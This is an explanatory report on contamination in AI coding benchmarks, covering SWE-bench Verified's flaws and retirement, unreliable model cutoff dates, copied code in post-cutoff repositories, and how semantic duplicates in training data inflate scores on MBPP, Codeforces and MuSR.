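OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 because the original SWE-bench had many vague tasks and many tests that rejected valid fixes, which made models look less capable than they were. OpenAI had developers review 1,699 tasks, with three people per task, and kept 500. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page says 93 developers took part. The review improved the tasks, but many of their solutions had already been public for years.

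The benchmark soon became a standard part of model announcements. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) reports that its scores also appeared in sales presentations and companies' plans for adopting AI tools. By early 2026 progress had slowed. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or the benchmark.

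OpenAI's reviewers found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 difficult tasks they audited. Some tests required details that the issue didn't mention, and others checked for separate fixes. One task from SymPy, a mathematics library, describes a single bug, but its tests cover three because the original pull request fixed all three. OpenAI considered the flawed tasks extremely difficult or impossible to solve from the description alone. Yet GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which was one of the first signs that the model had seen some of the answers.

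OpenAI then automatically searched for contamination in GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. For each task, GPT-5 received the description, tests and reference solution, then questioned the target model for up to 15 turns to draw out remembered details. Another model rated how much the target had revealed. When the evidence looked strong, OpenAI also checked whether GPT-5 had itself revealed too much to the target. OpenAI's staff reviewed the examples that the company published.

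The GPT-5.2 example is convincing evidence of contamination. The prompt mentioned a Django function that should not query the database when the username is missing. The model reproduced the fix, including a check for a missing password, which the prompt hadn't mentioned. The model could have learned about this check from a later snapshot of Django.

Given only a task's identifier, Gemini 3 Flash produced both the fix and details from the issue. A snapshot of Django's code would not normally include the issue text, so the model was probably also trained on the issue page, the benchmark or something that quoted one of them.

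The evidence for Claude Opus 4.5 is weaker. The model quoted several lines from Astropy, an astronomy library, along with the comment above them. But the fix deleted those lines, so the model could have learned them from a snapshot taken before the fix. The prompt had also already described the behaviour that the fix stopped. The example therefore shows that the model had seen the project, but not that it had seen the fix.

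These examples show that at least some tasks were contaminated, but not how many, or how much contamination raised each model's score. OpenAI did not publish a contamination rate. Even so, the flawed tests and the contamination reinforced each other, which gave OpenAI enough reason to stop using the benchmark. On 23 February 2026 it announced that it had stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores, and recommended that other developers do the same and use SWE-bench Pro instead. It had found some contamination in SWE-bench Pro too, but the cases were rarer, and no model reproduced a complete fix word for word.

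OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro in July, five months after making it, because its audit found about 30% of the public tasks broken. According to Ganhotra, the best score on those tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI had also noted signs of memorisation beside GPT-5.5's SWE-bench Pro score when it announced the model in April. In a footnote to its Claude Opus 4.7 announcement, Anthropic disclosed that its own memorisation checks had flagged some of the tasks in both benchmarks.

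Scores on SWE-bench Verified kept rising after its retirement. The testing company Vals AI measured Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 95.00% in June 2026. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) gives the leading score as 97.00% on 1 September.

Such scores are hard to reconcile with OpenAI's audit, which found flaws in 59.4% of 138 tasks, or about 82 of the benchmark's 500. A system that scores 97% fails only 15 tasks, so it must have passed at least 67 of the flawed ones. It may have passed some by guessing the function names the project's developers chose, and OpenAI may have overestimated how hard some of the tasks were. But exposure to the original fixes is an obvious explanation that can't be ruled out from the score alone.

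Epoch AI, a research group, still runs the benchmark but labels it "Flawed". Epoch uses the 484 tasks that run reliably on its systems, blocks internet access and deletes any project history from after the issue. These precautions stop a model from looking up the fix during the test, but they can't remove anything it learned in training.

### Published tasks as training material

Snapshots contaminate benchmarks by accident, but AI developers also deliberately train on benchmark-style tasks. Turning a bug into a good test item involves setting up a working software environment and automatic tests, which also make the bug a good training example for reinforcement learning.

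Badertdinov and colleagues designed SWE-rebench for both training and evaluation. They released 21,336 tasks from 3,468 repositories and described them as particularly suitable for reinforcement learning. Their quality labels are also useful for training, since a test that rejects correct fixes would penalise a model for good work. The release includes the 294 tasks in their original benchmark, so a developer who trains on all of it also trains on the test. Other researchers had already trained open-source coding agents on SWE-bench Extra, an earlier collection from the same group.

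Reinforcement learning on a task exposes the model to it more directly than training on a snapshot does, because a snapshot contains the repaired code but nothing linking it to the issue. The model practises on the issue itself, so it can learn whatever details the tests require, even if the developer never shows it the reference solution. The item is still contaminated, because the task was in the training data.

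BenchChecker isn't designed to detect this. If maintainers have since rewritten the repaired code, the patch test may label a task clean even though the model was trained on it. A similar problem arises when a model is trained on a project's complete change history, which includes fixes that the current code no longer contains. For that case, Wu and colleagues suggest excluding every task from any repository the model appears to have seen. On SWE-bench Verified, this would leave no tasks for the closed models they examined, because the repository test was positive for all 12 projects.

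Developers can train on old tasks and still have a fair test if they split the tasks by date. The original SWE-rebench release covers issues created before 1 May 2025, so a developer could train on all of it and test on issues from that date onwards. LiveCodeBench's problems have contest dates, so a developer could similarly train on problems from 2023 and test on problems from 2024.

The test window has to begin after the latest data from any stage of training, including the pretraining of the model the developer started with. If that model has a cutoff of June 2024, contest problems from the first half of 2024 may already be in its training data, even if the developer uses only 2023 problems for later training. Synthetic training data can also cause contamination. If a model with a later cutoff wrote the practice problems, it may have reproduced some from the test window.

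Even a correct split doesn't make every comparison fair. When Spiesberger and colleagues trained a model on half of MBPP, its score on the other half rose too. A model trained on hundreds of old LiveCodeBench problems may likewise do better on new ones because it has learned the format and the usual tricks. The new problems can be clean for both this model and one without that training, but the difference between their scores would partly measure preparation for LiveCodeBench.

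## Does a model's stated cutoff date show what it has seen?

A model's stated cutoff does not guarantee that the developer trained it on nothing newer, though evaluators often assume it does. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel et al., 2025) points out that developers usually publish a cutoff to tell users when the model's answers may become unreliable.

Training may leave a model with little information about the months just before its stated cutoff, or it may include material from after that date. Only the later material could contaminate a post-cutoff benchmark, but most available measurements are better at detecting missing information than at detecting this material.

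### How to infer an effective cutoff

*Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone et al., 2024) introduced a way to estimate how recent a model's knowledge of a source is. It defines the effective cutoff for a source, such as Wikipedia, as the date of the version that the model matches most closely. A model's effective cutoff can differ from source to source.

They measure the match by perplexity, which is low when a model finds a text easy to predict. For a text of *n* tokens,

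perplexity = exp(−(1/*n*) × Σ log *p*ᵢ),

where *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gave to token *i* after reading the tokens before it. The researchers took about 5,000 of Wikipedia's most edited pages and collected a version of each for every month from April 2016 to April 2023. They averaged the perplexities for each month, leaving out the most extreme values, and took the month with the lowest average as the effective cutoff. If a model predicts the June 2019 wording best, its effective cutoff for Wikipedia is June 2019, whatever date its developer published.

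The method worked well on three models trained on the Pile, a public text collection. Their perplexity was lowest on Wikipedia versions from March 2020, the date of the Pile's Wikipedia copy. But the RedPajama open models, whose training data included a March 2023 copy of Wikipedia, best matched versions from mid-2019.

The training data were public, so the researchers could look for the cause. Much of the text came from Common Crawl, an archive of repeated web crawls. A crawl from 2023 can pick up a site that still displays the 2016 version of a Wikipedia article. More than 80% of the Wikipedia documents in RedPajama's training data were versions from before 2023. Developers' filters for repeated documents missed many near-copies, including a pair that differed only in spacing. The old versions therefore outnumbered the new one, and the model learned them best.

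Old copies of a source can end up in a model's training data even when its developers exclude the original. The training data for another model, FalconRW, excluded every page on Wikipedia's own site, yet the model matched Wikipedia's wording from around January 2020 because other sites had copied the articles. Public code has the same problem, since forks preserve old versions of a project and can be included in the training data even if a developer excludes the original repository.

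RedPajama's training data included the 2023 copy of Wikipedia, even though its estimated effective cutoff is in 2019. The estimate shows which version the model learned best, but a benchmark builder needs to know the latest version in the training data. An early effective cutoff therefore doesn't justify testing a model on older items.

### Estimates for newer models

Later studies ask models about dated events, which avoids the need for token probabilities. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) tested a range of models on 1,713 questions about news from 2021 to 2025 and used an algorithm to find the event dates at which each model's accuracy dropped. For GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights, accuracy dropped at September 2023, although OpenAI gives a cutoff in mid-2024. For Claude Sonnet 4, it dropped at February 2023 and again at December 2024. The researchers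 suggest that separate stages of training may explain the two dates, but they can't check this without access to the training data.

In *HindsightBench*, Jia (2026) tested 15 models on their recall of past financial outcomes and found effective cutoffs up to eight months earlier than the stated ones. This is consistent with Cheng and colleagues' finding that a model's knowledge often declines well before its training data ends.

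Cases in which a model's knowledge continues past the stated date are more worrying. In *FinCutBench*, Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 multiple-choice questions about financial facts for each month from January 2023 to September 2026. They plotted each model's accuracy by month and fitted a curve that starts high, declines and then stays low. They call the first month at the low level the boundary. OpenAI states a knowledge cutoff of 16 February 2026 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30 April 2026 for GPT-6 Astra, but both models had a boundary in June.

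The researchers count these gaps as two and four months, which slightly overstates them. A model whose knowledge stopped on 30 April would already be at the low level in May, so a June boundary suggests about one extra month of knowledge for Astra and three for Sol.

The result for Astra is also much more reliable than the one for Sol. When the researchers repeated the analysis on resampled questions, 97% of the runs again placed Astra's boundary in June, but only 33% placed Sol's there. Sol's plausible range began in March, which would fit OpenAI's stated date. Some of the extra knowledge may also come from good guessing, since a model that knows the economy up to April can use that to guess answers to questions about May.

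Anthropic gives Claude Haiku 4.5 a reliable knowledge cutoff of February 2025 and a training data cutoff of July 2025. Li and colleagues put the model's boundary in February, with a plausible range ending in April. Their test, which had hundreds of questions, therefore matched the reliable knowledge cutoff but gave no sign of training data from as late as July. This suggests that a low score on recent facts is weak evidence that a model has seen nothing recent.

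Asking a model for its cutoff is even less reliable. Pęzik and colleagues found that Grok-4 gave its cutoff as November 2023, a year earlier than the date given by its developer, xAI, and that GPT-OSS-120B gave September 2021. Models may also decline to answer questions they could get right. When Li and colleagues let GPT-6 Astra answer "I don't know" to questions about January to September 2026, it did so 96% of the time. When they made it choose an answer, it was right 54% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

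None of these studies tested knowledge of code. A developer may collect code and news on different dates, so a cutoff date estimated accurately from news questions may still be wrong for bug fixes. These tests would also miss recent programming tasks used only in post-training, because the model would learn nothing about elections or share prices from those tasks.

### What developers publish

Li and colleagues compared developers' official dates for ten models with their own measurements. Seven of the ten are below.

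| Model | Release | Stated knowledge cutoff | Stated training data cutoff | Measured boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 30 April 2026 | A date for some of the data | June 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 July 2026 | 16 February 2026 | None found | June 2026 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 September 2026 | March 2026, but January 2025 for some subjects | None found | March 2026 |
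| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 7 October 2026 | June 2026 | June 2026 | June 2026 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15 October 2025 | February 2025 | July 2025 | February 2025 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, October update | 17 October 2026 | None found | A date for some of the data | June 2026 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 14 August 2026 | None found | None found | March 2026 |

Anthropic is the only one of these developers to give a separate date for all of the training data, but evaluators can easily use the wrong date. Its developer documentation compares models by their reliable knowledge cutoff, which is February 2025 for Haiku 4.5. Anthropic's help page *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* lists July 2025 for the same model. An evaluator who used the February date would admit items from March to July that may be in the training data. Anthropic's current *Models overview* also gives one date per model and refers readers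 to another page for the two cutoffs.

Google's exception for some subjects shows that one date may not describe a whole corpus, but the exception doesn't help an evaluator much unless Google also says how recent the code is.

Developers of models with downloadable weights often publish less about cutoff dates. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) notes that DeepSeek-V3.2 has no publicly stated cutoff, and Li and colleagues found none for any of the four Qwen models they tested. Researchers have to combine different kinds of date. For example, *Re-Search* (2026) lists knowledge cutoffs and training data cutoffs in one column. It gives May 2025 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, but that date covers only some of the training data, and Jia estimates July 2025.

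European law has begun to produce better information about what models are trained on. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content on an official template (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026, *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*). According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the summary must include the period over which the developer collected data from websites.

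OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra gives the latest date on which the company acquired or collected training data. Li and colleagues report this date as no later than 6 August 2026, which is more than three months after the model's stated knowledge cutoff of 30 April and four weeks before its release. Text collected in August may be years old, but an evaluator can't assume that the training data stop at the cutoff. SWE-rebench tasks from May 2026, for instance, may be in the training data.

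The summaries vary in quality. The AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* project assessed 80 of them and found vague and incomplete information. Later summaries may be better, since enforcement of the requirement began only on 2 August 2026.

### How newer data get in

A company can publish an accurate cutoff for pretraining and still use newer data in post-training. Paleka and colleagues warn that a stated cutoff may cover only the pretraining data, while the company continues to collect users' preferences between answers. Those preferences probably contain little information about a particular bug fix, but programming tasks used for reinforcement learning could contain a lot. Suppose a developer's pretraining data end in January 2025 and it then trains the model on the original SWE-rebench collection, which includes issues created up to the end of April. The model would have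 been trained on tasks dated up to three months after its pretraining cutoff.

Developers may also continue training a model after its first release. When DeepSeek updated V4.1-Flash in October 2026, it added "1017" to the name. For the base model, DeepSeek had given a date of May 2025 for some materials and disclosed web crawls from about 2024 to 2026, but Li and colleagues found no overall cutoff for the update. Evaluators can at least tell from the new name that results for the earlier version may not apply.

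An update is harder to notice when the model's name stays the same. Li and colleagues warn that a company may later change the model behind a name, so they recorded the dates of their tests as well as the names. The provider's identifier for Claude Haiku 5.5 included a version date, 7 October 2026, but the one they used for GPT-6 Astra, `gpt-6-astra`, did not. A reader who sees only that name cannot tell whether two tests months apart used the same model.

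Paleka and colleagues say that the vast majority of companies version their models so that the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, do not change after release, so unannounced retraining is probably the exception. If the weights are downloadable, an evaluator can avoid the problem by keeping a copy and reusing it.

A hosted model can also receive new facts without retraining. Paleka and colleagues cite reports that the standing instructions for Anthropic's Claude chat app mentioned Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, although the model's cutoff was November 2024. This matters for forecasting tests but matters little for bug-fixing tests, since a company has no reason to put the fix for an obscure bug in those instructions.

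### Test questions sent to hosted models

Evaluators can expose a test themselves, because testing a hosted model requires sending the tasks to its developer, which may keep them and use them to train later models. *Leak, Cheat, Repeat* (Balloccu, Schmidtová and colleagues, 2024) calls this indirect data leaking.

"Leak, Cheat, Repeat" reviewed 212 papers that evaluated OpenAI's GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 between late 2022 and October 2023. In 90 of them, the researchers had used the ChatGPT website, where OpenAI's policy allowed it to train on users' content. Those 90 papers exposed about 4.7 million samples from 263 datasets to OpenAI.

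That figure measures what OpenAI could have used, whether or not it did. Balloccu and colleagues also assumed that a paper had used a whole dataset if it did not mention sampling, which may have inflated the total. On the other hand, they could not count unreported trial runs. They found no evidence that any of the 90 teams had opted out of having their data used for training.

A company that wants to remove such material may struggle to find it. Evaluators often surround a question with instructions or change its wording, so a search for the original text can miss it. The instructions also make the text more useful for training, because they explain what to do with the question. Balloccu and colleagues cite evidence that training on such text can improve performance even when the text doesn't include the answers.

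Whether a test item can end up in training data depends partly on how evaluators access the model. The OpenAI policy that Balloccu and colleagues quote excluded content from business products and content sent through the API, the interface that lets other software use a model. In its current report on Claude Sonnet 5.5, Anthropic says that some training data may come from users' feedback and bug reports, or from other users who gave permission. An evaluator who reports a strange answer could therefore submit a test item by accident. The equivalent description for Claude Opus 5.5 lists only "user data", so it is less clear which user content may be included.

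A company can keep data without training on them. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page, for example, describes a requirement to retain data for 30 days for safety monitoring. But evaluators can't inspect the company's training sets, so they have to trust it to use the data only for that purpose.

Testing a hosted model is probably a minor source of contamination for benchmarks built from public bug fixes, because the issue and the fix are already online. It adds a copy of the task in the benchmark's format, along with the model's attempts at a solution. If the weights stay fixed, this can't affect the version being tested, but it can affect the next one.

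### Where to draw the line

Evaluators can leave a safety margin after the stated cutoff. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, use a 30-day margin in one of their checks on forecasting models. They describe published cutoffs as approximations and assume that the developer did no fine-tuning on later data. Thirty days is enough if the cutoff is rounded to the month or slightly wrong, but not if post-training continued for several months after it. Paleka and colleagues recommend a margin of a few months.

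The alternative is to use only items dated after the model's release, as SWE-rebench does for the results it leaves unmarked.

Suppose an evaluator tests GPT-6 Astra on 1 November 2026 with a benchmark that gains 50 tasks a month, close to SWE-rebench's recent rate. If the model's true pass rate is 60%, its measured score on *n* tasks has a standard error (a typical size for the error due to chance) of √(0.6 × 0.4/*n*). The choice of boundary then affects the standard error as follows.

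| Boundary | Window opens | Tasks available | Standard error | Opens after 6 August? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated knowledge cutoff | 1 May | About 300 | 2.8 points | No |
| 30-day margin | End of May | About 250 | 3.1 points | No |
| Three-month margin | End of July | About 150 | 4.0 points | No |
| Release date | 3 September | About 100 | 4.9 points | Yes |

The 30-day margin excludes few tasks, but it still lets in more than two months of tasks from before OpenAI's latest disclosed collection date. Even the three-month margin ends about a week before that date. A four-month margin would be long enough, but it would end only a few days before the release. Paleka and colleagues expected that as developers move their cutoffs closer to their release dates, a margin of a few months would become much the same as waiting for the release.

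The evaluator could also start the window just after 6 August, which would leave about 140 tasks. This is better informed than adding an arbitrary margin to the knowledge cutoff. But the disclosed date applies only to some of the data, so other data could have been added later, before release.

Counting only tasks from after the release date discards about two thirds of the tasks in this example, and many of those may be clean. A score on tasks from after the stated cutoff is still useful for a first look if the evaluator labels it as provisional. A close comparison between models, or a claim that a score is free of contamination, justifies waiting for tasks from after the release date. The evaluator should also record the exact model version and test date, and restart the window if the developer updates the model.

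Selecting code by date does not protect a benchmark if the model can find the answer during the test, for example in a newer copy of the software.

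## Is newly committed code new to a model?

Repositories created after a model's training data ended can still contain code that was in that data, even when the evaluator knows the exact cutoff date. Programmers often copy existing code, and the copy usually gets a new date.

### How old code gets a new date

Forks are the most obvious copies. GitHub labels a fork with the repository it came from, so a benchmark builder can exclude them. But a project that someone downloads and uploads again under their own name has no such label.

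Programmers also "vendor" libraries, which means copying someone else's source code into their own project. The commit that adds the library may contain thousands of lines that are years old. Old code also appears in a new commit when a team moves a project to GitHub from another system without its history. Many new web applications start from a template, so their first commit contains much the same files as thousands of other projects.

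Dates in Git, the software that records commits, can be misleading too. Each commit has an author date, for when someone wrote the change, and a committer date, for when someone last applied it. Both normally come from the clock on the programmer's computer, and the programmer can set either by hand. If a programmer reapplies a 2021 change on top of newer code in 2026, the change keeps its 2021 author date but gets a 2026 committer date. A benchmark builder who filters by committer date would mistake it for new code.

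GitHub records when someone opens an issue or creates a repository, so a wrong clock on a developer's computer can't affect the dates that SWE-rebench, SWE-bench-Live and RepoBench use. But a correct issue date doesn't guarantee a new fix. For example, a fork's developers might fix a bug in 2023, and the original project might adopt their fix in 2026, after one of its users reports the bug. The issue would be from 2026, but any snapshot of the fork taken after the 2023 fix would contain the answer.

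The amount of copying varies by programming language. Wu and colleagues cite *DéjàVu*, a 2017 study by Lopes and colleagues of duplicate code on GitHub, as evidence that Java programmers reuse more code than Python programmers do.

### Old code in repositories from late 2023

Wu and colleagues also looked for old code in a post-cutoff benchmark. They tested 580 RepoBench repositories created between 6 October and 31 December 2023 with BenchChecker's repository test, which checks whether a model can complete distinctive fragments of a project. They counted a repository as showing signs of memorisation if *p* was below 0.05.

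| Model | Repositories flagged | Share of 580 | Flagged beyond the 29 expected by chance | Repositories with *p* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-34B | 78 | 13.4% | 49 | 292 |
| DeepSeekCoderV2-Lite | 82 | 14.1% | 53 | 278 |
| GPT-4o | 68 | 11.7% | 39 | 290 |

The researchers describe this as approximately 15% of the repositories, but some of those flags are probably false. A test with a 5% threshold flags up to 5% of unfamiliar repositories by chance, which is 29 of 580. The true number may be a little lower because hits come in whole numbers. For instance, with 20 fragments and a 10% chance of a hit by guessing, a repository needs five hits to get a p-value below 0.05. A model that is only guessing gets five or more hits 4.3% of the time, which would produce about 25 false flags.

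Even if 29 flags were false, 39 to 53 repositories would remain for each model, or roughly 7% to 9% of the total. This assumes the test uses the right chance rate. If the model could guess 15% of the fragments rather than 10%, the same five-hit threshold would flag about 99 repositories without any memorisation.

The last column of the table makes that explanation less likely. A *p* of 1 means the model got no hits. At a chance rate of 15% and with 20 fragments per repository, only about 22 repositories would have no hits, but each model had at least 278. The results look more like a mixture of mostly unfamiliar repositories and a minority that produced many hits. That minority could contain copied code or unusually conventional code that is easy to guess.

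Another possible explanation is that the models' training data overlapped with the window. Wu and colleagues describe the overlap with the reported cutoffs as minimal, but Jain and colleagues give GPT-4o's cutoff as November 2023, in the middle of the window. DeepSeek's model came out in June 2024, so its release date doesn't rule out an overlap either. But CodeLlama still had 78 flags, even though Meta released it in August 2023, before any of these repositories existed. GPT-4o, which might have seen some of the repositories, had the fewest.

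In at least one case the copying is plain, since all three models' flags included the collection of older Java teaching projects described earlier.

The main evaluation of BenchChecker provides further evidence of copying. Wu and colleagues included popular repositories created after September 2023, which the models could not have seen. The repository test wrongly flagged between none and 29.8% of them, depending on the model and benchmark, and the researchers attribute 90.3% of these errors to reused code. For example, one business application was built on a common template for Spring, a Java framework, and the model completed rare names such as `AuthorizationScope`. The researchers count these flags as false positives because the repositories were not in the training data. However, some of the code in them was, so the flags are still a correct warning for a benchmark builder.

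It is harder to say how much this raises scores. On RepoBench, models exactly reproduced the missing line up to 60% more often in repositories the test flagged as familiar than in those it treated as unseen. Exposure may not explain all of that gap, because conventional code is both easier to complete and more likely to be flagged. The test also flags whole repositories, while the benchmark scores individual lines, which may be new even if the surrounding code is old.

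A similar check shows how hard it is to separate memory from convention. Tang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *DEVOPS-GYM*, screened repositories for a benchmark of building, monitoring and repairing software. They took 20 snippets from each repository, gave a model the first 50 tokens of each snippet, and compared the next 50 tokens it generated with the original. Even in the repository with the lowest rate, the testing framework JUnit, 10% of the snippets looked memorised. They attribute this to common patterns and standard configurations, which is plausible, but JUnit has been public for many years, so models may have memorised those snippets. To find out how often ordinary code looks memorised, researchers need code that is certain to be new, and a recent date doesn't guarantee that.

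### One problem in many places

The answer to a test item may also be much older than the item. One exercise in MBPP, which dates from 2021, asks for a function that reverses only the vowels in a string. In Olmo 3's pretraining data, Spiesberger and colleagues found a Java file that does this, with a comment giving its creation date as 2018. The file tries out the function on "leetcode", among other words, which suggests that its author was working on an exercise from that site. MBPP's solution, written in Python, collects all the vowels and then puts them back in reverse order, while the Java program swaps them from both ends of the string.

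More recent problems can spread in the same way. Suppose a programmer publishes a scheduling algorithm in a repository in 2024 and explains it in a blog post with simpler variable names. Someone else shortens it in a forum answer, and a researcher includes it as pseudocode in a paper. In 2026 a contest organiser who has seen none of these writes a problem that needs the same algorithm. The contest date is correct and the problem statement is new, but a model could have learned the solution from any of the four sources.

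Removing one copy leaves the other three. If a filter had a 90% chance of catching each copy independently, it would remove all four only 66% of the time. For a common exercise with 50 copies, it would almost never catch them all. Spiesberger and colleagues found tens of duplicates for a typical MBPP item, and up to about a hundred, but only a few for a typical Codeforces problem.

The same is true of bug fixes. In 87.0% of the cases where BenchChecker's patch test missed a fix that was in the training data, an older fork, release or revision had preserved the fix.

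Training data can still contain benchmark solutions after a deliberate attempt to remove them. The builders of The Stack, an earlier version of the code collection discussed above, searched it for text from MBPP and HumanEval, another set of short Python exercises, and removed what they found. Riddell, Ni and Cohan (*Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models*, 2024) then searched part of the remaining code. They compared each reference solution with every stretch of code of the same length, kept the 500 closest matches, and checked those with a plagiarism detector that ignores variable names and layout. They found a perfect match by one of the two measures for 20.8% of MBPP's solutions and 18.9% of HumanEval's.

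Their examples show why a single method isn't enough. One file contained an MBPP solution with every line commented out. A person or a language model can still read it, but the plagiarism detector scored it zero because commented-out code does nothing. Comparing whole files would also miss a solution that is one short function in a long file.

These matches probably helped the models. StarCoderBase, which was trained on The Stack, solved 41.6% of the MBPP problems overall but only 33.8% after Riddell and colleagues removed those with a perfect match. They also found that models trained on a different collection generally did worse on the matched problems than on the rest, so exposure is a more likely explanation than the matched problems being easier.

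### How the Olmo 3 search worked

Training texts can contaminate a benchmark even when they aren't exact or near-exact copies of its test items. Spiesberger and colleagues searched a random 1% of Olmo 3's pretraining data and all of its post-training data for texts that would teach a model to solve a test item, however different the two looked.

They first used an embedding model to turn every text into a list of numbers, called a vector, so that texts with similar meanings have vectors pointing in similar directions. The similarity of two vectors **a** and **b** is the cosine of the angle between them:

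cos(**a**, **b**) = (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| |**b**|).

For each MBPP and Codeforces item, they found the most similar 0.1% of texts in each of five training datasets and examined either the top 100 of these or a random 100. To identify duplicates, they had Gemini 3 Flash compare the item with each of the selected texts, since two texts can be about the same topic without posing the same problem. A stronger Gemini model then checked the pairs that Flash flagged.

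The researchers tested the first judge on 190 pairs they had labelled themselves. It recognised at least 96% of the pairs with the same task, and wrongly marked as duplicates at most 5.5% of the pairs that weren't. It was weaker when the test item was a special case of the training text, missing 30.4% of such pairs for Codeforces and 16.5% for MBPP.

The search found duplicates for 75.9% of 468 Codeforces problems. The researchers regard this as a lower bound because the judge missed more duplicates than it falsely reported and the search covered so little of the pretraining data. Checking only the closest text for each problem would have found duplicates for just 28.4% of them. Easier problems were more likely to have duplicates.

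The researchers then had a language model sort 2,350 of the duplicate pairs by type.

| How the training text relates to the test item | Codeforces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Almost word for word | 15.3% | 2.2% |
| Same problem in other words | 9.9% | 19.3% |
| Same task in another programming language | 0.3% | 7.9% |
| Same problem in another human language | 1.6% | 1.0% |
| Opposite version of the problem, solved by the same logic | 1.6% | 4.1% |
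| More general problem that includes the test item | 8.0% | 22.6% |
| Different problem solved by the same algorithm | 63.2% | 42.9% |

The last row is the largest for both benchmarks and the most debatable, because a model that saw the algorithm taught through a different problem still has to recognise that it applies, which many people would call skill.

The category also depends on the judge, which for Codeforces was instructed to decide whether exposure to the training problem could help solve the test problem. Sharing only a common technique did not count. This definition is reasonable for studying what helps a model, but it means the 75.9% figure covers much more than problems copied into the training data.

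A duplicate's solution may also be wrong or too slow. One Codeforces problem asks about strings of up to 200,000 characters, and the matching training text includes a program that tries every substring. There can be 20 billion substrings, so the program would run out of time on the larger tests. An MBPP item asks for the volume of a sphere, and its match is a short C-style function that divides 4 by 3 as integers. In C this gives 1, so the answer is wrong. Both pairs still count as duplicates because the judge compares the tasks and doesn't check whether the training text has a working solution.

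### Why filters miss most of these duplicates

Spiesberger and colleagues ran the filters that several AI companies have described on the duplicates they had found. OpenAI's filter for GPT-4, which looks for shared strings of 50 characters, removed 6.5% of the Codeforces pairs, the most of any single filter. Anthropic's filter for Claude Opus 4.5 removed 0.8%. All the filters together removed 10.9% of the Codeforces pairs and 0.6% of the MBPP pairs.

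This is unsurprising, because almost all of these filters look for shared text and most of the duplicates share very little. The figures may also somewhat understate how many duplicates the filters can catch. The Olmo team had already filtered its data, which probably removed some of the easiest matches before the search began. The 6.5% is the share of the remaining duplicates that another filter would remove, and the same method might catch a larger share in unfiltered data.

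*TRACER* (Di, Huang and Zhang, 2026) uses a language model to detect overlap between benchmark tasks and training data. It rewrites every task description in a standard format, uses embeddings to discard unrelated pairs and has the model classify the rest. On 540 pairs that people had labelled, drawn from three code benchmarks and three post-training datasets, TRACER with GPT-5 found 91% of the overlapping pairs, compared with 17% to 58% for three earlier methods. Of the pairs it flagged, 93% did overlap. One of the earlier methods also used GPT-5, so the improvement didn't come only from having a better model.

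The cost was about $129 for 13,489 pairs, or roughly one cent each, which is affordable for a small post-training dataset. A pretraining corpus has billions of texts, so a developer would have to use the embeddings to discard nearly all of them, and any duplicate discarded at that stage would never reach the language model. The 91% figure doesn't cover all such losses, because the test pairs came only from those with fairly similar embeddings.

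Spiesberger and colleagues trained smaller models to do the same job with less compute. Their MBPP classifier found 89% of the duplicates in a validation set and wrongly flagged 3 of 420 other pairs. But they estimate that in real training data, only about 4 in every 10,000 examples duplicate a given MBPP item. Used alone on 10,000 examples, a classifier with those error rates would find three or four duplicates and wrongly flag about 71 harmless texts, so it would need a similarity search to narrow the candidates first.

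A model developer may also have good reasons to keep some duplicates in the training data. Removing every text that explains how to flatten a list or reverse a string would give a cleaner test of those exercises, but it would also make the model a worse programming assistant.

### What training on duplicates does to scores

Finding duplicates doesn't show that they raise scores. In the experiment described earlier, Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on duplicates of half of MBPP. They also trained it on non-duplicate texts with similar embeddings, and tested every version on HumanEval.

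| Training material | MBPP, exposed half | MBPP, other half | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | 46.4% | 55.3% |
| Exact duplicates | 63.0% | 48.8% | 49.2% |
| Semantic duplicates | 55.1% | 53.6% | 67.0% |
| Similar texts that aren't duplicates | – | 48.8% | 53.1% |

Exact duplicates therefore added 16.6 points on the exposed half and 2.4 on the other, while semantic duplicates added 8.7 and 7.2. The rounded figures given earlier come from the paper's introduction, which appears to have swapped the 2.4 and the 8.7. The results table is more plausible because the exposed half gains more from both kinds of duplicate.

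The researchers call a gain "shallow" if it extends to other items in the same benchmark but not to related benchmarks. The HumanEval results complicate their argument. After training on semantic duplicates of MBPP, the model improved by 11.7 points on HumanEval, more than it did on MBPP. It seems to have become better at short Python exercises generally. The standard errors are between 3 and 4 points, so the exact sizes of these gains are uncertain.

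The clearest case of shallow generalisation comes from MuSR, a set of murder mysteries that test reasoning. Training on duplicates of half the mysteries raised accuracy from 66% to between 86% and 88% on both halves. Scores on another set of detective puzzles stayed flat, but those were a weak test of whether the model's reasoning had improved, because it was close to guessing on them from the start. On ZebraLogic's logic puzzles, semantic duplicates barely helped, and one heavily altered version made the model worse.

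The researchers then tried a more realistic proportion of duplicates. They took 10,000 ordinary training examples and replaced 500 of them with semantic duplicates of 125 mysteries, four for each, which matched the estimated rate of 4 in 10,000 for a single test item. After ten passes through the data, three models scored between 10 and 11 points higher on the *other* 125 mysteries than versions trained without the duplicates.

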